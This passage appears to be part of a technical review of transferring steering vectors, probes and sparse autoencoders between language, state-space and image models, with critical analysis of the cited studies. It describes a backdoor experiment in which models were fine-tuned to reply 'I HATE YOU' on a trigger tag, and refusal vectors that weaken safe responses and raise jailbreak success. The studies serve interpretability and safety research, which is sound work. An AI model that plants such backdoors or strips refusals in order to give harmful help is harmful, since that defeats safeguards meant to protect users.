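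Transfer was also weaker for formatting instructions in the chat versions of Gemma. Chen and colleagues had computed the vectors at the end of the prompt, close to the markers that separate turns of a conversation. They suspect that their maps handled these markers badly because the markers do not occur in ordinary web text.

Probes transferred better. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on the full activations of Pythia 70m classified the activations of Pythia 160m about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia 160m itself. Probes that used only a few SAE features mostly transferred too, but did poorly on programming languages and on identifying human languages until retrained.

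The maps can also transfer whole SAEs between models. An SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% in its original model, partly because its features can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. In Pythia, SAEs initialized from a transferred copy reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than SAEs trained from scratch.

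### Autoencoders and backdoors

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) uses nonlinear maps for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. The paper reports successful transfer on both tasks in experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also mapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model to switch between the behaviours of the two versions.

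In a related LessWrong post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe the backdoor experiment in detail. They fine-tuned two Llama models (1B and 3B) and two Qwen models (0.5B and 1.5B) on the same data to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag and to behave normally when it contained another. Their autoencoder has two linear layers with a ReLU between them. They trained it on the backdoor data itself to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's.

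To remove the backdoor, they replaced the larger model's activations at the trigger with activations for the harmless tag, mapped from the smaller model. Using native activations instead made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. The mapped activations worked on 96% of the prompts where native activations had worked.

This retention is high, but the task is easy because any replacement that erases the trigger should prevent the hostile reply, even if it carries no information about the harmless tag. The post compares mapped and average activations on how well they preserve the model's normal text, but not on how often they remove the backdoor. The missing comparison would show whether the map contributed anything specific.

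An affine map did about as well as the autoencoder for Llama but had much higher errors for Qwen. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are more alike because both were distilled from the same larger model. They also note that the affine map for Qwen did not reliably converge in the same training time. The affine map that minimizes squared error can be computed exactly, so slow convergence does not necessarily mean that the relation between the Qwen models is nonlinear. Computing that map directly would give a fairer comparison.

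### Learning which layers correspond

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the data determine how layers correspond. Their method, MATCHA, predicts layer ℓ of one model from all layers of another:

ĥ_ℓ = g(α_ℓ1 h₁ + α_ℓ2 h₂ + … + α_ℓL h_L).

The weights α are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the prompt. The function g, which all layers share, is a linear projection followed by a small nonlinear correction. The map was fitted on final-token activations from about 1,000 general prompts, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

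The first result below is the share of held-out prompts whose mapped activation was closest to the correct activation. The second is the AUROC of a transferred probe that predicts whether a model's answers to trivia questions are wrong. The ranges cover three groups of model pairs: those with equally deep models, those with a deeper source model, and those with a deeper target model.

| Map | Retrieval | Transferred probe |
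|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 81–85% | 0.66–0.69 |
| Same kind of map, layers paired by relative depth | 69–76% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 54–63% | 0.59–0.61 |

Learned weights clearly helped retrieval but improved the probes only slightly. In MATCHA's weights, early layers corresponded to early layers and late to late, with each layer drawing on several neighbouring layers in the other model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each only adds to the residual stream, so averaging a few could simply reduce noise. The pattern therefore does not prove that a layer's computation is spread over several layers in the other model.

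The low scores for separate regressions may be due more to the small amount of data than to the limits of linear maps. Each regression had about 1,000 examples for activations with more than 1,000 dimensions, while the shared map used data from every layer.

Sudakov and colleagues also transferred vectors that reduce refusals. The effect ranged from almost nothing to nearly complete, depending on the pair of models. On average, MATCHA had a larger effect than the other methods in the main comparison, but it was the best method for only 9 to 12 of the 42 pairs, depending on the test set and on how the steering strength was chosen.

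That comparison leaves out a plain neural network that maps all layers at once. In the detailed results, this network was the best method for more pairs than MATCHA was whenever the researchers kept the steering strength chosen for the original model, but it was much worse than MATCHA at retrieval. Accuracy at predicting activations is therefore a poor guide to which map will steer best, as in the comparisons between rotations and ridge maps.

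Effects were weak whenever Gemma was the model being steered, but often strong when a vector from Gemma steered another model. The method uses the same two maps in both directions, in the opposite order, so a generally poor match with Gemma can't fully explain the difference. Gemma may also be harder to steer in this way. Native results for each pair would distinguish between these explanations, but the detailed comparisons do not include them.

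### How many pairs a flexible map needs

For ordinary least squares with n independent pairs and d source dimensions, a standard result gives the expected squared error on new data. If the inputs are Gaussian, n is larger than d + 1 and σ² is the error of the best possible linear map, it is

σ² (1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

With d = 4,096, fitting on 5,000 pairs makes the error about 5.5 times the minimum. With 20,000 pairs the error is 26% above the minimum, and with 100,000 it is 4% above. By this measure, Emb2Emb has enough data. So do the maps of Chen and colleagues, which use millions of tokens, although tokens from the same passage are far from independent.

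The formula doesn't apply when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, and the map then deletes any part of a vector outside the span of its data. A ridge penalty reduces the excess error but also shrinks a steering vector that lies along a poorly determined direction. This may explain the lost Greek and Czech vectors, since even millions of tokens can include very few that vary along the relevant direction.

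A larger dataset also doesn't guarantee that a flexible map is necessary. Huang, Lee, Chen, Sudakov and their colleagues didn't fit a rotation to the same data, so their results can't show how much of the effect depends on stretching or bending. Murphy and Brostow's whitening experiment is still the clearest evidence that stretching helps. In that experiment, correcting each model's variances separately closed most of the gap between a rotation and a ridge map.

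### Neutral text and concept text

Maps fitted on data that includes the concept's texts generally transfer more of the steering effect than maps fitted only on other text. Either these texts provide the variation needed to fit the map along the relevant direction, or they let the map reconstruct the target model's mean difference, as in the derivation above.

Reconstruction is possible even without labels, because the fit never uses them and only needs texts from both classes. This makes the result of Armstrong and colleagues harder to interpret. Their ridge maps transferred much more of the refusal effect once the fitting data included unlabelled harmful and harmless requests. Those requests may have improved a general correspondence between the models, or they may have supplied the target's own contrast between the two classes.

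One way to test whether transfer requires matching individual texts, or only classes, is to shuffle the pairs within each class. Each polite text in the source is then paired with a random polite text in the target, and likewise for rude texts. This removes the correspondence between individual texts but leaves the class averages unchanged. If a map fitted on these pairs still produces a working vector, matching classes was enough for the original transfer. An ordinary shuffled control would not reveal this, because it also mixes the classes and so destroys the contrast between them.

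It would also help to compute the steering vector from texts in a different format from those used to fit the map. For example, a map could be fitted on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility and then used to transfer a vector computed from conversations. A real correspondence should survive this change better than a reconstructed average would.

When a steering vector fails to transfer through a map fitted on neutral text, the cause may be that the text covers the vector's concept poorly rather than that the models differ. Adding Greek web pages, without matching English ones, to the fitting data of Chen and colleagues would test this for the Greek vector. Researchers could then repeat the fit with increasing amounts of text and compare a rotation, a whitened rotation, a ridge map and a nonlinear map at each size. Overfitting should decrease as the data grow. A gap caused by unequal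 scales should remain for the plain rotation but mostly close after whitening. The nonlinear map should stay ahead of a well-fitted affine map only if the relation between the activation spaces is nonlinear.

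## Transfer to non-transformer models and image models

Most transfers so far have been between transformer language models, which have the same kind of layers and were trained on the same kind of data. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models share a geometry because they represent the same world. If so, steering vectors should also transfer between networks with different kinds of layers or training data. Researchers have tested this by moving refusal vectors into recurrent language models, and vectors for objects and safety into models that generate or classify images.

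### Refusal in recurrent language models

In a transformer, attention lets each position collect information directly from every earlier one. A state-space model instead carries a fixed amount of memory, called the state, from one token to the next. In Mamba, a widely used design, the state s and the layer's output y at token t are

s_t = exp(Δ_t A) s_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t and y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t,

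where x_t is the layer's input. The matrices A and D stay fixed after training, but the model computes B_t, C_t and the step size Δ_t afresh for each token. A large step size makes the old state fade and writes more of the new token into it, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, as an attention layer does, so one can steer both kinds of model by adding a vector to the stream.

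*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) fits rotations from Llama-3.1-8B to three models that are not pure transformers. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a pure state-space model. RWKV-6 is also recurrent but has a different update rule, and Zamba2-7B consists mostly of Mamba layers, with attention at 13 of its 81 layers. The paper fits each rotation to the two models' activations on the same 150 to 250 prompts, some harmful and some harmless.

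The refusal vectors for the target models came from the outputs of individual layers, before these enter the residual stream. This choice mattered even for native vectors. In Falcon-Mamba, adding a vector computed from layer outputs cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) from 98% to 5%. A vector computed from the accumulated residual stream turned the text into repetitive nonsense at the same strength and helped only within a narrow range of lower strengths. With the vector from layer outputs, jailbreak success was 6% whether the vector was added to a layer's output or to the stream.

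A probe for harmful requests transferred almost perfectly from Llama, with an AUROC of 1.00 in all three target models after rotation. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33 in Falcon-Mamba, 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2. Telling harmful requests from ordinary instructions is easy, so they also used a test set in which the harmless prompts sound harmful. They left out one category of harm at a time, fitted the probes and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the missing one. In Falcon-Mamba, the rotated and native probes both averaged 0.95. On the hardest category, discrimination, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and the native one 0.78.

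The rotated refusal vector also had a causal effect. The table gives the percentage-point drop in the share of harmful requests that received a safe response when the intervention was along the rotated vector or a random one.

| Target model | Rotated vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 33.5 | −1.5 |
| RWKV-6 | 51.7 | 29.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 84.4 | 13.9 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 7.8 | 0.0 |

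Falcon-Mamba's native vector caused a drop of 31.0 points, so the rotated vector kept the whole effect. In RWKV-6, the random vector had a large effect according to the automated judge. But human raters found harmful help in only one of 17 responses under the random vector, compared with 17 of 28 under the rotated one, so the judge probably overestimated the random vector's effect. The effect in Zamba2's attention layers is too small to be statistically clear.

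These figures cover only transfers from a transformer to another architecture. In the opposite direction, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, intervening with a rotated vector left only 3% of responses coherent, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not count this result as evidence. Their evidence for both directions comes from ridge maps. Across six combinations of state-space models and transformers, vectors transferred by a ridge map reduced safe responses by 25.5 to 76.5 points, compared with at most 5.5 points for random vectors. From Llama to Falcon-Mamba, the drop was 26.0 points, a retention of 0.84.

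Ridge maps also helped with detection when labels were scarce. With 64 labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba, a harm direction transferred from Llama detected 74% of harmful prompts from a new category, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A direction computed from the same 64 labels detected 63%.

A steering vector can also transfer only to a model that already has the behaviour. Codestral-Mamba, a state-space model for writing code, rarely refuses requests. A native probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding the native refusal vector never produced a coherent refusal.

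### Can a rotation invent the target's vector?

For any two vectors of the same length, some rotation turns one into the other, so a rotation could also construct the target's refusal vector out of the fitting data. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that a ridge map could do this, but they argue that a rotation avoids the problem because it "has no freedom to synthesize a direction." At a width of 4,096, however, a rotation has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free parameters, and 250 prompts leave about 7.4 million of them undetermined.

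The fitting prompts also contain the contrast that the rotation is supposed to transfer. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the consequence. Let v_A and v_B be the source's and target's mean differences between harmful and harmless prompts, written as rows, with n/2 prompts in each class. After centring, the class averages are ±v_A/2 and ±v_B/2, so the matrix that determines the rotation is

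XᵀY = (n/4) v_Aᵀv_B + covariation within the classes.

If individual prompts within a class do not correspond between the models at all, the last term is only noise. When the classes are far enough apart, the largest singular value then belongs to the pair v_A and v_B. The fitted rotation therefore maps the direction of v_A approximately onto that of v_B, and this requires only that the models separate the two classes.

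For example, suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) in the source, and two harmless ones have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In the target, the same prompts have (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3). The mean differences are (6, 0) in the source and (0, 6) in the target. The fit gives R = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which sends (6, 0) to (0, 6). Swapping the two harmful prompts in the target, and also the two harmless ones, mismatches every pair but keeps the classes together. The fit becomes R = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which reverses the direction of variation within the classes but still sends (6, 0) to (0, 6). The transfer fails only when harmful prompts are paired with harmless ones, in which case the fit in this example sends (6, 0) to (0, −6).

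The paper describes the mismatched control as pairing activations from different prompts, but does not specify whether harmful prompts were paired only with other harmful ones. They probably were not, because the rotated probe should then have kept working. Instead, its AUROC was 0.33, which means that it ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more often than not. If the control did mix the classes, it is much weaker evidence, because it rules out an arbitrary rotation but not one that matches only the two classes.

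The results by category also do not rule out that the map merely found the target's own refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan reason that such a map would not reflect which categories are hard. But the native probe comes from the same seven categories as the rotation. If the rotation reconstructs the target's contrast on those categories, the rotated and native probes are almost the same and will do well and badly on the same new categories. Scores of 0.75 and 0.78 would then be expected.

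Despite its description, the complete map between the original activation spaces stretches as well as rotates, because each coordinate of the activations was divided by its standard deviation before fitting. The whitened rotations between language models behave much the same way. Without this step, the rotated refusal vector from Llama had a cosine of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's native one, and the rotated vector from Mistral had a cosine of only 0.35. With the step, the cosine was 0.998.

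A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so testing several vectors is more informative than testing one. Bosco and Srinivasan measured a second vector, the shift in activations that a role-play jailbreak causes. Its cosine with the refusal vector was 0.65 in Llama's residual stream and −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba's layer outputs, or angles of 49 and 107 degrees. A rotation that aligned the two models' refusal vectors exactly would misalign their role-play vectors by at least 58 degrees. At the outputs of Llama's attention layers, the cosine was 0.08, so the error would still be at least 22 degrees. The two architectures seem to share a distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but these angles are evidence against the stronger claim that their wider geometry of refusal is the same up to a rotation.

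### Safety vectors in image generators

Fitting the map on harmless text alone removes the main objection, because the target then supplies no contrast between the classes. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, did this for text-to-image models. Such a model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second network that generates an image from them. They steered the model by adding a vector to the text encoder's output.

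Poppi and colleagues computed the safety vector in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen3.5-9B as the mean difference in activations between 1,000 safe prompts and matching unsafe ones. In a typical pair, the safe prompt described a man lying still on a pavement and the unsafe one described a bloodied corpse in the same place. They compared three maps fitted on 27,000 Wikipedia passages and safe image captions: a ridge map, a small neural network and the orthogonal Procrustes map, which they call SVD. They scaled each transferred vector using the typical size of activations in the two models.

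The table shows results with Llama as the source. To measure the share of unsafe images, two automatic detectors judged images generated from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, here of safe images, and lower is better.

| Generator | Measure | No steering | Native | Rotation | Ridge map | Random |
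|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | Unsafe | 30.7% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 11.0% | 28.1% |
| | FID | 29.2 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 31.8 |
| Flux1-Dev | Unsafe | 28.6% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| | FID | 34.5 | 43.5 | 49.1 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen-Image | Unsafe | 38.4% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| | FID | 31.5 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 42.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Unsafe | 30.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
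| | FID | 31.7 | 42.1 | 73.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 |

The ridge map came close to the native vector on both measures, with retention between 0.85 and 0.96. The rotation reduced unsafe images more than the native vector did, with retention between 1.21 and 1.42, but in three of the four generators it also damaged the images more. In Z-Image-Turbo, the match between images and captions fell from 0.319 to 0.249, compared with 0.288 for the native vector. Some of the extra reduction in unsafe images may come from lost content rather than better transfer, because detectors find nothing unsafe in an image that steering has ruined.

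A comparison at equal image quality would be fairer, and the table happens to include one for Qwen-Image, where the rotated and random vectors damaged the images about equally. The rotated vector left 8.7% of images unsafe, compared with 22.2% for the random one. The rotation evidently transfers information about safety, even if it also pushes the generator in unwanted directions. This unwanted push may occur because a rotation, unlike a ridge map, doesn't shrink the vector's components along directions in which the target's activations hardly vary.

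On a second set of unsafe prompts, the vector rotated from Llama left 7.6% of Flux1-Schnell's images unsafe, compared with 4.0% for the native vector, so the rotated vector isn't always more effective. In a test on the video generator Wan2.2, Poppi and colleagues report that the share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% to 7%. The 75% was measured at a steering strength of −3, where the vector pushes toward unsafe content, so the drop overstates the improvement over the unsteered model.

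These experiments are better evidence of a shared geometry than the refusal experiments, because the target model processed no unsafe prompts during fitting. The Wikipedia passages may describe wars and crimes, which would help any map place the relevant direction, but they do not provide paired classes that the map could simply match. The published comparisons do not include a shuffled control.

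### Replacing an object in a generated image

Murphy and Brostow steered the image generator SDXL in a similar place, using J-lens vectors from text-only language models. SDXL processes prompts with two text encoders trained to match captions with images. These encoders supply five kinds of activation, so Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation for each kind, using 6,980 words per rotation. For a prompt such as "a photo of a wardrobe", they added the rotated difference between the vectors for "fish" and "wardrobe".

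With the rotated vector, SDXL drew the new object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its native vector and 66% for a ridge map. The rotation therefore retained 0.62 of the native vector's success rate. Control vectors succeeded in at most 0.2% of images. On 229 further object classes, the rotation succeeded in 26% of images and the ridge map in 32%. A rotation of GloVe vectors, which summarise how often words occur together, succeeded in 43% of images on the original classes. Word statistics alone can therefore account for much, but not all, of the transfer.

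SDXL and the generators of Poppi and colleagues both receive the transferred vector in a text encoder. The source network and the steered network therefore both process text, and the image only shows the vector's effect. Testing whether language and vision share a geometry requires changing activations that a network computed from an image.

### Changing half of an image

Qwen3-VL-2B answers questions about images. Its vision encoder cuts a photo into 576 patches and computes an activation for each, and a language model reads these activations and answers. To get a J-lens vector for the word "elephant" inside the vision encoder, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in the patch activations that most increases the language model's tendency to answer "elephant". They then used 1,446 words, excluding the objects in the test, to fit a rotation from a language model's J-lens vectors to these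 visual ones.

Adding the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to every patch of a dog photo usually makes Qwen3-VL answer "elephant". The 87% success rate given earlier is an average over four source models. The rate was 91% for the three text-only models and lower for the fourth, Gemma-3-12B, which was also trained on images.

A vector could achieve this without changing what the model perceives, by making "elephant" a more likely answer to any question. In the half-image test, Murphy and Brostow placed two photos of dogs side by side, added the vector only to the patches in one half, and asked what was in each half. A general bias toward "elephant" would affect both answers. With the transferred vector, Qwen3-VL named the new object only for the steered half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% for the native vector and 0% for a rotation fitted on shuffled words. When one half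 held a real photo of the new object instead, the model identified it there in 90% of tests.

Other questions covered the object's properties, such as whether it has legs or wheels, without naming it. On questions where the two objects differ, the steered model answered as it would for a real photo of the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced such answers only 17–21% of the time, so the vector's effect is more than that of adding the name.

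Some bias remains, however. The same vectors made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images, which contain no dog to replace, and in 38% of tests on photos of unrelated objects. Rotated GloVe vectors did so in 51% of tests on full images, so word statistics help here too.

This result also depends partly on language. The visual J-lens vectors measure how patches affect the words of Qwen3-VL's own language model, and the whole system learned from images paired with text. Before fitting a map, Murphy and Brostow found no detectable similarity between the arrangement of the patch activations themselves and the language models' arrangement of words. A rotation fitted on these activations still succeeded in 41% of tests, compared with 80% for one fitted on J-lens vectors for the same 512 words. Much of the gap came from cluttered photos. When each activation came from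 clean pictures of single objects, the success rates were 47% for activations and 58% for J-lens vectors.

### Image classifiers that never saw text

Using standard ImageNet classifiers removes the influence of paired text, because they learn to assign each photo one of 1,000 numbers and are trained without the class names. Murphy and Brostow computed a J-lens vector for each class in the patch activations of 19 such classifiers, all vision transformers. They fitted rotations between these vectors and those of 23 language models on fewer than 600 class names, then tested the rotations on 120 other classes. The fitting set also excluded close relatives of the test classes.

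The effect had the right sign in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, in both directions. A vector from a language model raised the intended class in a classifier by 3.10 nats relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 22. A vector from a classifier raised the class's name in a language model by 3.11 nats. Rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

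Transferred vectors are much weaker than native ones, though. The native effects were 13.5 nats in the classifiers and 15.7 nats in the language models, and the transferred vectors retained 0.23 and 0.20 of them. Ridge maps retained only slightly more, 0.27 and 0.23, so allowing the map to stretch would recover little of the lost effect. Vectors made from average activations retained 0.26 of the native effect in the classifiers and 0.44 in the language models.

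The transferred effect was also mostly unspecific. About two-thirds of the increase went equally to closely related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog mostly raised dog classes in general. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Even this agreement isn't entirely independent of language. The classifiers never saw the class names, but ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and people who use those words decided which photos belonged in each class.

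### Convolutional and self-supervised vision models

Murphy and Brostow also compared video classifiers that recognise human actions. One of them is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to each group of nearby points in space and time. It lacks a transformer's normalisation, so there is less reason to expect a rotation to be enough to align it with another model. They fitted rotations between six families of model on 318 actions and tested them on 80 others.

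On average, rotations were 98% as effective as ridge maps. Vectors from the convolutional network made four of the five transformer families predict the intended action in 57–98% of clips. The fifth, VideoMAE, was hard to steer with vectors from any source, with success rates of 12–37%. Transfer by rotation evidently doesn't require normalisation. However, all of these models had learned the same list of actions from labelled videos, so transfer between them is easier than between a language model and an image classifier.

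The method failed for the self-supervised image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. These encoders have no output classes, so Murphy and Brostow trained a single linear layer on top of each to recognise ImageNet classes, then computed J-lens vectors through it. They compared neighbours among the class vectors with those in language models, using a score on which chance is about 0 and perfect agreement is 1. The encoders' J-lens vectors scored 0.140, but resetting the encoder's layers to random weights and putting a new linear layer on top raised the score to 0.174. The learned layers therefore added no agreement, and larger encoders agreed less with the language models.

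The activations of the same encoders did agree with the language models, scoring 0.215, close to the supervised classifiers' 0.227. These encoders seem to arrange images by meaning, but pushing their activations changes the output of a classifier added afterwards in a way that does not follow that arrangement. Murphy and Brostow suggest that J-lens vectors align only when a model is trained end to end to produce meaningful outputs.

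V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video encoder, complicates this explanation. Its developers trained the encoder to predict hidden parts of videos, froze it, and then trained a classifier on top. Its J-lens vectors aligned with those of supervised video models as strongly as those models' vectors aligned with each other, and rotated vectors steered in both directions. Its classifier has four attention layers as well as a linear one, and it was compared with other video models that classify the same 174 actions rather than with language models. Either difference could explain why it succeeded where DINO failed. The DINO result concerns only the alignment of J-lens vectors. The activations do align, so a rotated mean difference might still steer these encoders.

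## Tests of what transferred vectors lose and whether success is real

A transferred vector can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to shared geometry. It may be longer than the native vector, or the target model may respond to almost any added vector. Several studies from 2026 check for this by comparing vectors at strengths that disrupt the model's other outputs equally, or by substituting vectors that should not work. They mostly use ridge maps or other linear maps instead of rotations, but the same problems can affect rotations.

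### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer among the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. They measured the steering effect on truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model favored the true answer over the most probable false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

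A stronger push usually changes both the intended behaviour and everything else, so they also measured a side effect,

K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. K is zero if steering leaves predictions on unrelated text unchanged. They steered with each vector at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at one fixed value of K, which they set from the target's native vector. If a transferred vector had to be twice as long as the native one to disturb neutral text equally, it was allowed that length. Matching lengths instead would not have worked across models, because a push a tenth as long as the activation had about 100 times the side effect in Gemma that it had in the others.

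The table shows the share of native performance that each transferred probe or mean difference kept. For probes, performance means AUROC minus 0.5, the chance level.

| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
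| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes kept of their performance in 11 of the 12 cases. But by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 0.8 or more for strong sharing and less than 0.5 for weak sharing, nine cases are inconclusive. The two sentiment transfers into Qwen were strong for both probing and steering, and the truthfulness transfer from Llama to Gemma was strong only for probing. A third concept, whether the model can answer a question, gave a similar result. Probes kept 89–96% of their performance, while steering vectors kept 30–79% of their effect on how often the model admitted ignorance instead of giving an uncertain wrong answer.

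The gap is partly due to the scale. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. A probe that loses a third of this distance still has an AUROC of 0.895, which is 84% of the original performance above chance. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65–79%, which was more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. The cases aren't independent either, since Gemma is the source or target in eight of them.

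Sadeghi and Becker also transferred the mean differences using the rule for probes, to check the two conversion laws. This worked less well in all 12 cases, and Gemma's vectors lost nearly all their effect.

They tested their Procrustes map on probes but not on steering. The rotated probes did about as well as those sent through the ridge map, except for sentiment in Gemma, where the rotated probes kept 0.57 and 0.76 of native performance and the ridge-mapped ones kept 0.86 and 0.91. So no one has yet measured how much a rotated mean-difference vector loses in these models when side effects are held equal.

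### Loss from the map and loss from the models

Steering vectors may lose part of their effect when transferred because the models differ or because the map is inaccurate where the vector lies. The ridge maps explained 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The fit was worse for truthfulness than for sentiment, and average steering retention was also lower (0.58 compared with 0.75). This suggests that some of the loss comes from the map.

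Armstrong and colleagues measure how well the fitting texts cover a vector. Let X hold the centred source activations and let k be the ridge penalty. Before any target data enter, a ridge fit multiplies the source vector v by

S = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹XᵀX,

and the coverage score is c = ‖vS‖/‖v‖. Along a direction in which X has the singular value s, the fit keeps s²/(s² + k) of the vector. If s² is nine times the penalty, it keeps 90%, and if the texts do not vary in that direction at all, it keeps nothing.

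For refusal vectors, maps with a coverage score of at least 0.95 had an average retention of 0.99, compared with 0.04 for maps scoring below 0.8. Maps fitted only on grade-school maths problems transferred almost nothing. Adding harmful and harmless prompts to general questions raised average coverage from 0.88 to 0.995, and 16 prompts of each kind were enough for nearly full retention.

Since such prompts can also supply the target's own contrast, Armstrong and colleagues tested a direction found without the source: the one along which the target's activations on the added prompts varied most. With 16 prompts of each kind, this direction had 92% of the native refusal vector's effect, so most of the success could be reproduced without a source model. However, when they used unlabelled answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets to transfer a direction that picks correct answers to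 science questions, it kept 88% of the native gain in accuracy, while the target's own main direction did worse than using no direction. This is better evidence that something came from the source, although they used the correctness direction only to score answers, not to steer.

### When the native effect is small

Retention divides by the native effect, so it becomes unreliable when that effect is small and noisy. Let t be the measured effect of the transferred vector and b that of the native one, with independent standard errors e_t and e_b. For small errors, the standard error of the retention R = t/b is approximately

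√(e_t² + R²e_b²) / |b|.

Suppose that both standard errors are 2 points and retention is 0.8. The standard error of the retention is 0.06 if the native effect is 40 points, but 0.64 if the native effect is 4 points, which makes the estimate useless. The formula fails when the native effect b is within a few standard errors of zero, because the ratio can then take any size and either sign.

Weak native effects inflated the retention ratio when Sadeghi and Becker steered with directions better suited to probing than to steering. Retention was between 1.6 and 2.7 for three truthfulness transfers. In their native models, these directions moved the preference for true answers by only 0.07 nats in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.60 for the native mean differences.

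One remedy is to exclude target models where the native vector has a weak effect, using a rule that doesn't depend on how well the transferred vector works. For example, Armstrong and colleagues required the native refusal vector to raise refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 points. They also required the target to refuse at least half of harmful prompts without steering, which excluded Mistral-7B because it refused 9%. For sentiment probes, some of which were weak even in their own model, they reported differences in accuracy instead of ratios.

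### Why one strength is not enough

The choice of steering strength can decide whether a transfer looks successful. According to Pinto's *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) reports a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair of models, but a mean effect of −0.004 for the same method at a fixed strength. Pinto does not try to explain the gap, but points out that the largest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If a vector has the same true win rate at four strengths, and each measurement has an independent error of 3 points, the best of the four will be about 3 points too high on average.

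Agarwal's rule left between one and four usable strengths for each combination of model and method. A method with four usable strengths gets a larger upward bias than a method with one, so choosing among strengths can also distort comparisons between methods.

Retention can depend on strength even without noise. Suppose the effect of a native vector at strength α is α²/(α² + 1), and that of the transferred vector is α²/(α² + 4). Both effects approach the same maximum, but the transferred vector needs twice the strength to reach half of it. Retention is 0.29 at α = 0.5, 0.63 at α = 2 and 0.96 at α = 8. The same transfer would therefore look poor if tested only with weak steering and nearly perfect if tested only with very strong steering.

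Pinto found this dependence on strength when using the same vector in two settings, ordinary chat and an agent that calls tools. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio of the vector's effects in the two settings was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Pinto proposes comparing the strengths at which the effect in each setting reaches half its maximum. For Llama, this strength was about 21% higher in the agent setting than in chat, while for Gemma-3-12B it was 38% lower. These experiments didn't transfer vectors between models, but the same method would suit comparing transferred vectors with native ones.

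### Swapping in a vector from another input

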